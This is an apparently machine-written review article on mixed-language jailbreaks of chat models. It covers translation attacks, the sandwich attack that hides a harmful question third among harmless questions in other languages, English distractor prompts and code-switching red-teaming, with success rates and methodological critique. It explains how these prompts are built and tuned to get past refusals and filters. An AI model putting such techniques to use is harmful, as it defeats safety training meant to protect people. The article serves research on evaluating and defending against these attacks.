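# Mixed-language jailbreak prompts and the sandwich attack

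## Safety training, languages and the first multilingual jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to produce content it was trained to refuse. Mixed-language jailbreak prompts combine a harmful request with other text in several languages. A model that refuses a request in plain English may answer the same request in such a mixture. The best-known version, the sandwich attack of 2024, places one harmful question among harmless ones, with the questions in different languages. Other versions mix languages within a single sentence.

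Mixed-language jailbreaks came after a simpler method. In October and November 2023, several research groups reported that translating a harmful request out of English could be enough to get a chat model to answer it. This has to do with how chat models are trained to refuse requests.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pre-training, a chat model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, and picks up many languages. At this stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations, including some where the right reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices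 to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies by how much people would prefer them. The developer then adjusts the chat model until its replies score well, which makes refusals more probable where people preferred them.

Safety training gives a model a statistical tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than code that checks each request against a list of forbidden topics. This tendency may be weaker on prompts that look unlike the training data. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) describes how company annotators try to get past the safeguards before release ("red-teaming"), so that the company can patch the gaps they find with further RLHF or with filters.

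Most of this safety work was in English. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute the problem to safety training that does not properly cover the languages a model learned earlier, in pre-training. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which compared four widely used models, found some evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages, but not enough to make safety training in those languages unnecessary.

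A guard model is a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the chat model, or replies before they reach the user. *Multilingual Blending* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists such external safeguards alongside RLHF and fine-tuning as standard safety measures. A guard model can stop a harmful reply from the chat model, but only if it recognises harmful content in the language used. Outsiders testing a commercial service may find it hard to tell whether the chat model or a guard model produced a refusal.

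That outsider has black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal states. Some jailbreaks need more, such as a well-known method that computes gradients to search for adversarial text and so requires access to a model's weights. The multilingual attacks of 2023 were all black-box attacks and needed little beyond a translation tool. Yong and colleagues reported that Google's translation service cost two US cents per thousand characters.

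The usual measure of how well an attack works is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge, human or automated, rules that the reply was harmful:

attack success rate = (requests that drew a harmful reply ÷ requests sent) × 100%

The attack success rate is the share of requests that draw a harmful reply, so 5 out of 520 gives 0.96%. Studies differ in which replies they count. Yong and colleagues' annotators counted a reply only if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one usable step towards it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Overload*, counted any reply that lacked stock refusal phrases such as an apology, so even nonsense could count as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences like this make many published comparisons of attack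 success rates invalid. Each figure below is therefore best compared with the baseline from its own study.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text in models' training data. The number of speakers is a poor guide to this. Deng and colleagues place Bengali in their lowest resource band, even though they cite a figure of about 285 million native speakers.

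The common yardstick is the Common Crawl corpus, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the pre-training text for many models. Song and colleagues sort languages by their share of it:

| Band | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% |
| Low-resource | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Extremely low-resource | below 0.01% |

These shares are rough. Common Crawl, the organisation that maintains the archive, runs an automatic language detector over HTML pages and counts only the main language of each, so a language that appears mostly as a few lines on pages in other languages is barely counted. The organisation also acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. Developers of commercial models rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so the bands are a substitute for figures that outsiders can't check.

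Papers also differ in how they classify languages by resource level. Deng and colleagues use three bands based on web share and count languages under 0.1% as low-resource. They class Vietnamese as high-resource, while Song and colleagues class it as medium-resource. Yong and colleagues ignore web share and follow a taxonomy based on how much labelled and unlabelled data exists for research, which makes Arabic and Hindi high-resource and Bengali medium-resource. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) labels Chinese low-resource, which is hard to reconcile with any of the other schemes. When two papers disagree about "low-resource languages", they may have tested different languages.

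Xu and colleagues doubt that data availability is the right measure. They point out that GPT-4 did much better on a translated exam in Indonesian, Ukrainian and Greek, all medium-resource languages, than in Mandarin and Japanese, both high-resource. They prefer to rank languages by how much their word order differs from English.

### Mixing languages, in speech and in prompts

Code-switching, alternating between languages within a conversation or a sentence, is common wherever people share more than one language. It appears in models' pre-training text and in ordinary users' messages, so a safeguard that treated every mixed-language prompt as an attack would wrongly flag many innocent questions.

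Prompts can mix languages at two levels. Take a harmless request: "My bread did not rise. What should I do next time?" In sentence-level mixing each sentence stays in one language and the languages differ between sentences, as when the first is in German and the second in Spanish:

> Mein Brot ist nicht aufgegangen. ¿Qué debo hacer la próxima vez?

In word-level mixing the words of one sentence come from several languages:

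> Mi Brot did nicht rise. What should ich hacer next vez?

A bilingual speaker might well produce something like the German and Spanish pair. The word-level version is odder because the language can switch at any word. A reader who knows all three languages can still follow it, and a capable model generally can too. Both kinds of mixing are useful to an attacker only if the model can understand the request.

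### The experiments of 2023

Yong and colleagues tested harmful requests written entirely in a language other than English. Like the other early studies, theirs did not set out to test mixed-language prompts. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, into twelve languages, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English for human annotators to label. GPT-4 gave harmful replies to under 1% of the requests in English, 53.08% in Zulu and 43.08% in Scots Gaelic. When an attack counted as successful if the request worked in any one of four low-resource languages, the success rate was 79.04%, compared with 21.92% for four medium-resource languages and 10.96% for four high-resource ones.

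The remaining two low-resource languages complicate the picture. In Hmong and Guarani about two thirds of the replies were neither harmful nor refusals. GPT-4 often just named the language, translated the request into English, or wrote nonsense. So scarcity of data seems to help an attacker only up to a point: the model has to know the language well enough to be useful in it. (Under a rule that counts every reply without a refusal as a success, the Hmong figure could have come out near 95% instead of 28.85%.)

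Deng and colleagues used better translations and a less extreme range of languages. They assembled 315 harmful requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from Anthropic's public red-teaming collection, and had native speakers translate them into nine other languages. They describe the result, MultiJail, as the first multilingual jailbreak dataset. They used GPT-4 as the judge after finding that it agreed closely with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

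ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave harmful replies to less than 1% of the unmodified English requests. Across the other nine languages, the average rate was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4, and the rate for low-resource languages was about three times that for high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues call this the unintentional scenario, because Bengali or Javanese speakers face the same weaker safeguards even when they don't intend an attack. Machine-translated requests drew harmful replies from ChatGPT slightly more often than native speakers' translations did (11.15% against 10.19%), so an attacker doesn't need to know the language.

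The two studies used different requests, different translators and different judges, but they tested the same version of GPT-4 and shared five languages besides English. Their results for those are mostly close:

| Language of the request | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
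| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

This is fairly good evidence that the effect was real and not an accident of one test set. It also suggests that the headline figure of 79% depends on much scarcer languages, especially Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and on counting a success in any language, which can't give a lower rate than the most successful single language. When Deng and colleagues counted a success in any of their three low-resource languages, GPT-4's rate was 22.86%, almost the same as Yong and colleagues found for their medium-resource group.

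The figures most often quoted from Deng and colleagues are higher still, at 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. They are averages over the nine languages from a second experiment, in which the researchers put a ready-made English jailbreak instruction from a public website before each request. The instruction accounted for most of both rates. With the request left in English, it produced 72.06% on ChatGPT and 28.25% on GPT-4, so changing the language of the request added roughly 9 and 12 points. The any-language rates for the two models were 44.76% and 27.30% without the instruction, and 99.37% and 79.05% with it. Later papers have confused the averages with these rates. *Sandwich Attack* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2024), for example, reports the averages as any-language rates.

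The prompts in that second experiment were already mixed-language, with an English instruction followed by a request in a language such as Thai or Swahili. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction too, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe output fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the steepest drop in low-resource languages. They suspected that the model no longer fully understood the instruction. If so, the mixed prompts worked because the model could understand the English instruction, while the request was in a language less likely to trigger a refusal.

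Xu and colleagues put the language switch between conversation turns. They first translated AdvBench into 52 languages and sent each request on its own to ChatGPT and five families of open models. On ChatGPT and most of the open models, attacks succeeded more often as a language's word order grew more distant from English. They then built two-turn conversations. The first turn was a harmless question, with a Wikipedia passage standing in for the model's reply, and the second was the harmful request in a different language. Switching from harmless English to a harmful request in another language worked better than sending the foreign-language request alone. When the harmless turn was in another language and the harmful request was in English, the models mostly refused.

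The asymmetry between the two language orders is the study's most informative result because it shows that the language of the harmful request mattered most, and that the switch added to an existing weakness. If switching languages were confusing in itself, both orders should have made the attacks more successful. Two things limit how widely the result applies. By the paper's own classification, three of the five open model families (Vicuna, WizardLM and Guanaco) had no safety alignment to defeat. Llama 2 did, and attacks on it had low success rates in every language, but partly because it also refused harmless questions.

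### Patches, and the move to mixtures

An obvious remedy was to add more languages to the safety training. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on only 500 example pairs across ten languages, which the model itself had written and translated from a few seed examples. The average rate of unsafe replies to plain translated requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. This approach may not always work so easily. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that safety training reduced harmful replies when it was done in high-resource languages, but brought little or no improvement when it was done in low-resource ones.

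Upadhayay and Behzadan overstated the case in early 2024 when they wrote that model creators had patched the earlier multilingual attacks, which "currently fail to work". In their own small check, Google's Bard refused one extreme question in each of five languages, but then gave some harmful replies when they asked about privacy violations in the same languages. Xu and colleagues had meanwhile tried translated requests on the two models that OpenAI released in November 2023, and both still answered some of them.

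The trend was nonetheless in the direction they described. When Song and colleagues sent 120 harmful requests to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in twelve single languages, the success rate ranged from zero in English to 5.83% in the worst language. The comparison with 2023 is rough, because they judged replies with an automated toxicity scorer, which may miss harmful advice in a calm tone, and did not test Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The gap between languages lasted longer among smaller open models. *MPO* (2025) found that three of them still showed a markedly weaker preference for safe replies in lower-resource languages. By 2026, according to *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), researchers had produced multilingual safety benchmarks and training methods to address the problem.

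In early 2024, simply translating a harmful prompt into another language worked less well than it had a few months before, at least against the leading commercial models. Adding Thai and Swahili examples to the safety data covers prompts in either language, but it does not necessarily cover a prompt that contains both, with a harmful question in one and harmless questions in the other. There are also far more possible combinations of languages than individual languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan built the sandwich attack to exploit this gap in coverage of mixed-language prompts.

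## How the sandwich attack is built and what its authors found

A sandwich prompt is a list of five questions in five languages, with an instruction to answer each question in its own language. The third question is harmful and the other four are harmless. Each question stays in one language, so this is sentence-level mixing. The attack is also black-box.

Here is the layout with a harmless question in the middle as well:

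| Position | Question | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¿Cuál es la capital de Portugal? | What is the capital of Portugal? |
| 2 | Combien de pattes a une araignée ? | How many legs does a spider have? |
| 3 | Warum ist mein Brot nicht aufgegangen? | Why did my bread not rise? |
| 4 | Di che colore è uno smeraldo? | What colour is an emerald? |
| 5 | Hoeveel dagen telt een schrikkeljaar? | How many days are there in a leap year? |

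A model that follows the instruction gives five answers, in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Dutch. An attacker needs only the third answer and can run it through a translation tool.

Upadhayay and Behzadan describe the languages in their prompts as low-resource, which is only loosely true. Their study used both Japanese, which Xu and colleagues class as high-resource, and Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class the same way. This is partly because, for one model, they used its developer's published figures to choose languages that each made up 0.1% or less of the training text. A language can be rare in one model's training data even if there is plenty of text in it on the web.

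A few attacks in 2023 had already mixed languages. Xu and colleagues did so in two-turn conversations. Upadhayay and Behzadan mention another study, in which Puttaparthi and colleagues sent ChatGPT 7,892 prompts built from 30 malicious questions, some of them combining English and another language in the same question. The sandwich attack added the harmless questions in more languages, which Upadhayay and Behzadan say draw the model's attention away from the harmful one.

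### Why the harmful question goes in the middle

Upadhayay and Behzadan arrived at the harmful question's position by trial and error. An early version had three questions, with the harmful one last, and the replies were harmless. When they added two more harmless questions after the harmful one, they started to get harmful replies. The harmful question was third in both versions, so the difference must come from what followed it. This test can't show whether it helps the attacker to have something after the harmful question, or whether a longer prompt helps wherever the extra text goes.

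The other reason for putting the harmful question third was the limit on reply length. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a service usually caps the number of tokens in one reply. When the harmful question came last, the model often answered the first questions at length and hit the cap before reaching it. When Upadhayay and Behzadan then asked the model to continue, it refused the harmful question. With that question in third place, the model reached it within the first reply.

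### Distractor prompts, an English precursor

Hiding a harmful request among harmless tasks predates the sandwich attack. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested about thirty jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, an early model from Anthropic. One method, which they called "distractors", made three unrelated requests in a row, all in English, and placed the harmful request inside the second.

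They tried it on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. A reply that carried out the harmless tasks and declined the harmful one counted as a refusal. The figures are the share of requests that drew a harmful reply:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Distractors | 44% | 47% |
| Weaker version, with one harmless task that the prompt then cancels | 19% | 0% |

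Both models also answered a harmless test question correctly when it replaced the harmful request, so they could follow prompts with this structure. With a single language and three tasks, the success rate on two of the best-guarded models of spring 2023 rose from almost nothing to nearly half.

Upadhayay and Behzadan acknowledge the resemblance but give two differences. Their prompt explicitly tells the model to answer every question, which in their view "counters the concept of distraction", and it specifies the language of each answer. The first difference seems weak, since the distractor prompt also asks the model to carry out every task, including the harmful one.

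The fixed answer languages are a real difference, and they make the two sets of results hard to compare directly.

### The main experiment

Upadhayay and Behzadan took 50 harmful questions from the Forbidden Question Set, ten about illegal activity and five from each of eight other categories, and translated them with Google's translation service. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had built the 390-question set in *Do Anything Now* to test jailbreak prompts that they found circulating online. They had GPT-4 write thirty questions for each of thirteen kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, then checked the questions by hand for relevance.

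They tested six models: Google's Gemini Pro and its Bard chatbot (used through the website), Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They asked each model fifty questions, and each of the 300 replies was labeled safe, unsafe or neutral.

The labelling happened twice. In the first round GPT-4 translated the replies into English and labelled its own translations. In the second, Google's service did the translating, GPT-4 labelled the English text, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. They regard the second round as close to the truth. The counts below are out of 50 for each model:

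| Model | Unsafe, reviewed | Safe, reviewed | Neutral, reviewed | Unsafe, GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 41 | 7 | 2 | 43 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 33 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31 | 14 | 5 | 30 |
| Gemini Pro | 29 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 19 | 29 | 2 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14 | 33 | 3 | 14 |
| All six | 167 | 115 | 18 | 142 |

Bard did worst by a wide margin, with unsafe replies to 82% of the questions, and Claude 3 Opus did best, at 28%. That difference is too large to be chance, but GPT-4 gave only five more unsafe replies than Claude 3 Opus, and a different set of 50 questions could easily have closed that gap. The ranking in the middle of the table depends on the labelling. Gemini Pro ties with GPT-4 when GPT-4 does all the labelling, but has ten more unsafe replies than GPT-4 after the labels are reviewed.

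Upadhayay and Behzadan report an overall success rate of more than 50%, with safe replies 38% of the time. The two versions of their paper list different models for these figures. The April 2024 preprint lists five and leaves out Claude 3 Opus, on which the attack did worst. The June 2024 workshop version adds Claude 3 Opus but keeps the same percentages.

The counts can be made to fit either list:

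| Models and labels | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, GPT-4 alone | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Six models, GPT-4 alone | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Five models, reviewed | 61.2% | 32.8% |
| Six models, reviewed | 55.7% | 38.3% |

My best guess would be

 that Claude 3 Opus joined the study late, since both abstracts announce five models and then name six. Whatever the history, a rate above 50% for all six models depends on the hand review.

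### What the models did instead of answering

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Bard mostly refused by replying that a question was harmful or against policy. Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2 sometimes replaced the harmful question with a different one and answered that. In one case, LLaMA-2 changed a question about a weapon into one about generating electricity. Gemini Pro also tended to copy all the questions word for word without answering any of them.

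Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute both behaviours to safety training. That is plausible for the swapped questions but doubtful for the copying, because they saw Gemini Pro do the same thing when the prompt contained no harmful question. Some responses that look cautious may instead come from a model losing track of a difficult prompt.

They also found that they could get harmful replies to the same questions from these two models by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, or the random seed, the number that starts off the random choices. A refusal on one attempt therefore doesn't mean a refusal on the next. If a question has probability *p* of drawing a harmful reply on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in *k* attempts is

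1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 20%, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. Upadhayay and Behzadan do not give the number of attempts behind each of the 300 labelled replies, so readers cannot tell whether the main results are rates from one attempt per question or from the best of several.

### How universal the attack was

The preprint calls the sandwich attack "universal", but "adaptive", the word in its title, describes the experiment better. "Universal" usually suggests that a single prompt format works almost everywhere, which was not the case here. The word is fair in the sense that an attacker can put any question in the middle of the list, and every model gave at least 14 unsafe replies.

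Upadhayay and Behzadan started with Bard. To choose a language for the harmful question, they asked Bard which languages were difficult for it, then sent it five questions about violating privacy in each of the five languages it named. They picked the language in which it declined only one of the five questions. Bard still refused a few categories of question inside the sandwich, so for those they added false claims that the request was lawful or had official permission. Adding such claims is a separate jailbreak technique, and the count of 41 for Bard does not distinguish the replies that needed it from the rest.

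The format that worked on Bard failed on LLaMA-2, which refused to answer the harmful question or changed it. Upadhayay and Behzadan rewrote the instruction and chose new languages after what they describe as exhaustive preliminary experiments. The order of the languages also mattered, since the model again refused or changed the question when one of them was listed first.

Neither version worked on the two GPT models. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed its weak languages only after the researchers used a role-play jailbreak, and one of the names, "Xjpsa", does not appear to be a language. A model's description of its own weaknesses is poor evidence, but this list did lead the researchers to a language that worked. They changed the languages and the format again.

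The results on Claude 3 Opus are the strongest evidence that the attack is general. A list of questions alone did not work on this model, but a prompt similar to the one for GPT-4, using the same five languages, did. Three models from two companies thus gave harmful replies to much the same prompt, although the success rate fell from 62% on GPT-3.5-Turbo to 38% on GPT-4 and 28% on Claude 3 Opus.

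Gemini Pro needed the largest change to the prompt, because no five-question version worked on it in any mix of languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan then built a "double sandwich" of nine questions in nine languages, with the harmful question fifth. They reasoned that because Gemini Pro accepted much longer inputs than the other models, its safeguards might also handle longer text.

They also write that they kept the model's "safety training" to a minimum in their requests to the service. A user can't alter a model's training, so this presumably refers to the adjustable filters that Google offers developers. Gemini Pro's 29 unsafe replies therefore come from a longer prompt and a service with its filters turned down, and someone using Gemini Pro through a product with stricter filters might have seen fewer.

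Upadhayay and Behzadan also noticed that the models usually declined a harmful question when it began with one polite opening and were more likely to answer when it began with another, so they reworded their questions to use the second. Part of the measured effect may therefore come from the phrasing.

All this tuning raises the question of whether the attack would have done as well on fresh questions. Upadhayay and Behzadan describe no separate set for the final test. Wei and colleagues had taken more care over this: they held back 317 requests, did not look at them until they had collected their data, and found that their three strongest attacks worked about as well on those as on the original 32. (Distractors were not among the three.)

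### The missing baseline

Measuring how much the sandwich added requires knowing how often the models would have answered the same 50 questions without it. Upadhayay and Behzadan state that the models decline harmful questions in English and in a single low-resource language, but they give no counts for the full set. Their small test of Bard suggests otherwise. Without the sandwich, Bard answered 13 of the 25 privacy questions across the five languages, including four of the five in the language they went on to use.

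Shen and colleagues did measure a baseline for the Forbidden Question Set. They put the questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English with no jailbreak, and counted a success whenever the model answered the question instead of refusing or merely describing the topic. For the nine categories in the sandwich study they found:

| Category | Questions in the sandwich study | GPT-3.5, no jailbreak | GPT-4, no jailbreak |
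|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 10 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Fraud | 5 | 0.7% | 9.3% |
| Malware | 5 | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Physical harm | 5 | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Hate speech | 5 | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Privacy violation | 5 | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| Government decisions | 5 | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Economic harm | 5 | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Pornography | 5 | 76.7% | 79.3% |

GPT-4 answered most of the questions about economic harm and pornography when asked them directly. Some of these questions are mild. For example, Upadhayay and Behzadan included one that is only a request to explain a type of adult content. An "unsafe" reply to such a question is little evidence of a jailbreak.

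Weighting the rates by the number of questions in each category gives a rough baseline for the sandwich study of about 22% for GPT-3.5 and 27% for GPT-4. The rates with the sandwich attack were 62% and 38%, so by this estimate the attack added about 40 percentage points on GPT-3.5-Turbo but only about 11 on GPT-4.

The estimate is crude because Shen and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of both models, and later versions may have refused more. They also used a different rule for success, and the 50 questions may not be typical of their categories. Still, the headline rate of over 50% includes some replies that the models would have given anyway, and for GPT-4 these could be the majority.

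### Language, length and distraction

A sandwich prompt differs from a plain English request in at least four ways: the harmful question is in another language, the prompt is longer, the model has other tasks to do, and the surrounding questions are in different languages from the harmful one. Upadhayay and Behzadan changed all of these at once.

The study did not include two conditions that would have separated the effects of the added questions, translation, and language mixing. The first, with all five questions in English, would show the effect of the other tasks and the added length without any change of language. The second, with all five in the language of the harmful question, would add the effect of translation. Only the difference between the second condition and the full sandwich would measure what mixing languages contributes.

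The closest comparison to the English condition is the distractor experiment of Wei and colleagues, in which prompts with three English tasks succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4. The sandwich attack succeeded 38% of the time on a later version of that model. Because the requests and model versions differed, these figures don't show that distractors are the better attack. But the distractor result shows that a harmful request placed among harmless ones can succeed without any foreign language, and this placement probably accounts for part of the sandwich's effect.

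The language must have mattered to some extent, at least for some models. When Upadhayay and Behzadan kept the five-question layout but changed the languages and the instruction, the attack went from failing to succeeding on LLaMA-2 and the GPT models. Because they changed both at once, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the languages.

Another useful control is a sandwich with nothing harmful in it, which would show how often a model or a judge makes mistakes on mixed-language text in general. The main experiment reports no counts for this control. The same researchers later used the format to test a guard model, and half of their 100 sandwich prompts were safe (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025, *X-Guard*).

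In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) independently reran the attack with a fixed layout and a plain English baseline. The sandwich beat plain English requests on all six models for which they report its results, by between 6 and 25 percentage points.

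## Mixing languages within a sentence

Yoo and colleagues reran the sandwich attack to compare it with their own method, code-switching red-teaming (CSRT), which puts words from up to ten languages into one sentence. Song and colleagues also tried word-level mixing at about the same time, in mid-2024, but built their prompts quite differently. Both groups got harmful replies far more often than with plain English. It is harder to tell how much of the increase comes from mixing, since a request in a single low-resource language also succeeds much more often than one in English.

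These prompts only loosely resemble ordinary code-switching. When people mix two languages in a sentence, one of them (the "matrix" language) supplies the word order and grammar while the other contributes words, as Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey of the field. Speakers switch where the two grammars line up, and they don't switch between a word's root and an ending attached to it. With eight languages in a sentence there is little chance of keeping to such rules. Here is a harmless sentence in five:

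> When 开门 la biblioteca vào 월요일?

It asks when the library opens on Monday, in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese and Korean.

### Code-switching red-teaming

Yoo and colleagues started from MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They gave GPT-4o all ten versions of each request and had it combine them into one. The mixed requests contain 7.83 languages on average, so GPT-4o often left some out. English makes up 20.9% of the text, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%. Yoo and colleagues used every prompt without filtering or rewriting.

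They tested ten models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, and seven open models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5 families. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was harmful, whether it contained a refusal, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. A reply could count as both harmful and a refusal, for example if the model apologised and then answered anyway. With Llama 3 8B, 19.7% of replies counted as both.

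For comparison, they sent the same requests in single languages and as sandwich prompts, with the harmless questions in low-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues print full results for six of the ten models. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Sandwich | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.4 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
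| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 6.4 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 19.0 | 22.5 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5 | 21.8 | 30.2 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 46.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 43.2 |
| Mean | 14.2 | 17.0 | 21.6 | 26.0 | 28.0 | 30.4 |

CSRT has the highest rate on every model except Claude 3 Sonnet, and its mean rate is more than twice that of English. But just translating a request from English into Javanese adds about 12 points on average, which is most of that increase. The sandwich adds another two points, and CSRT a little over four.

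This comparison comes close to the control missing from Upadhayay and Behzadan's original sandwich study, and it suggests that the sandwich format adds little once the request is in a low-resource language. The match is inexact because Yoo and colleagues do not specify the language of the harmful question in their sandwich prompts. The average difference of two points is smaller than the sampling error for any one model, which is about two and a half points for 315 requests at a success rate of 30%. Still, the sandwich prompts succeeded more often than Javanese alone on five of the six models, so the format probably has a small real effect.

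The English rates are surprisingly high. In tests by Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful replies to under 1% of the same English requests, while Yoo and colleagues report about 14% to 15% for the two OpenAI models. They also report that 98.84% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies to English requests contained a refusal. If both figures are right, at least 14% of its replies both contained a refusal and were harmful. Some of those may be ordinary refusals that GPT-4o wrongly labelled as harmful. Comparisons across a row of the table are therefore more useful than the absolute rates.

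### The 46.7% figure

Yoo and colleagues state in their abstract that CSRT achieved 46.7% more attacks than existing methods in English, and elsewhere they describe this as a relative increase. That figure doesn't match the results for the six models in the table, where the mean rises from 14.2% to 30.4%, a relative increase of 114%. The increase for each model is at least 90%.

The figure might be an average over all ten models, but Yoo and colleagues print no English rates for the other four. It is possible to work out what those rates would have to be. Let *e* be the average English rate of the four missing models and *c* their average CSRT rate. A relative increase of 46.7% in the ten-model mean requires

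(6 × 30.38 + 4*c*) ÷ (6 × 14.20 + 4*e*) = 1.467

which simplifies to *c* ≈ 1.467*e* − 14.3. If the four models answered harmful English requests as often as the other six, their CSRT rate would have to be only 6.5%, so mixing would have made them safer. For mixing to have had no effect on them, their English rate would have to be above 30%, which is worse than any model in the table.

Neither seems likely, because the four missing models are larger members of the same open families, and Yoo and colleagues report that larger models gave fewer harmful replies to mixed prompts. The 46.7% figure may be a slip, since CSRT's success rate on Qwen 1.5 7B is 46.74%. The printed results support a rise of about 16 percentage points on six models, so that figure is best left aside.

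### Refusal and understanding

The share of replies containing a refusal fell on every model, again in percent:

| Model | English | Javanese | Sandwich | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 98.84 | 59.87 | 55.60 | 52.73 |
| GPT-4o | 99.18 | 67.00 | 64.19 | 54.18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.96 | 77.49 | 71.07 | 67.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.51 | 48.24 | 49.03 | 45.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 94.37 | 61.02 | 53.19 | 52.11 |
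| Mistral 7B | 96.88 | 56.38 | 58.43 | 53.85 |
| Mean | 97.5 | 61.7 | 58.6 | 54.2 |

Between English and CSRT the average refusal rate dropped by 43 points while the success rate rose by only 16. Many of the lost refusals must have become harmless replies of some other kind. In one case GPT-3.5-Turbo took a violent request for a language question and offered translations of a common phrase. Comprehension, the share of replies that were relevant to the request, fell too:

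| Model | English | Javanese | Sandwich | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 94.16 | 67.87 | 69.03 | 65.40 |
| GPT-4o | 89.05 | 59.33 | 70.41 | 67.22 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.43 | 61.75 | 73.44 | 80.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.18 | 54.89 | 59.17 | 78.11 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 90.16 | 68.33 | 75.34 | 85.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.08 | 66.76 | 73.98 | 70.18 |
| Mean | 92.8 | 63.2 | 70.2 | 74.4 |

All but one of the models scored higher for comprehension of the mixture than of Javanese. Yoo and colleagues write that GPT-4o ranks second for comprehension of the mixed prompts, but it ranks fifth in their results. The comprehension measure is flawed because it counts a plain refusal as a relevant reply, so a model that refuses nearly everything in English will get a high score.

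Harmless questions avoid this problem. When Yoo and colleagues asked the same six models ordinary factual questions, average accuracy was 75% in English, 56% in a mixture of languages and 49% in Bengali. So mixing languages makes a question harder to understand, but less so than writing it entirely in a low-resource language. This may partly explain CSRT's advantage over Javanese, since a model must understand a request to give a useful harmful answer.

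### The exception of Claude 3

On Claude 3 Sonnet the usual order breaks down. CSRT succeeded 3.18% of the time, less often than the sandwich (7.25%), Javanese alone (8.89%) or Korean alone (13.40%). The other two Claude 3 models, the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus, resemble it in one respect:

| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Sandwich | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.38 | 9.80 | 11.32 | 7.87 | 9.04 |
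| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27 | 13.40 | 8.89 | 7.25 | 3.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.27 | 7.81 | 6.51 | 5.93 | 3.21 |

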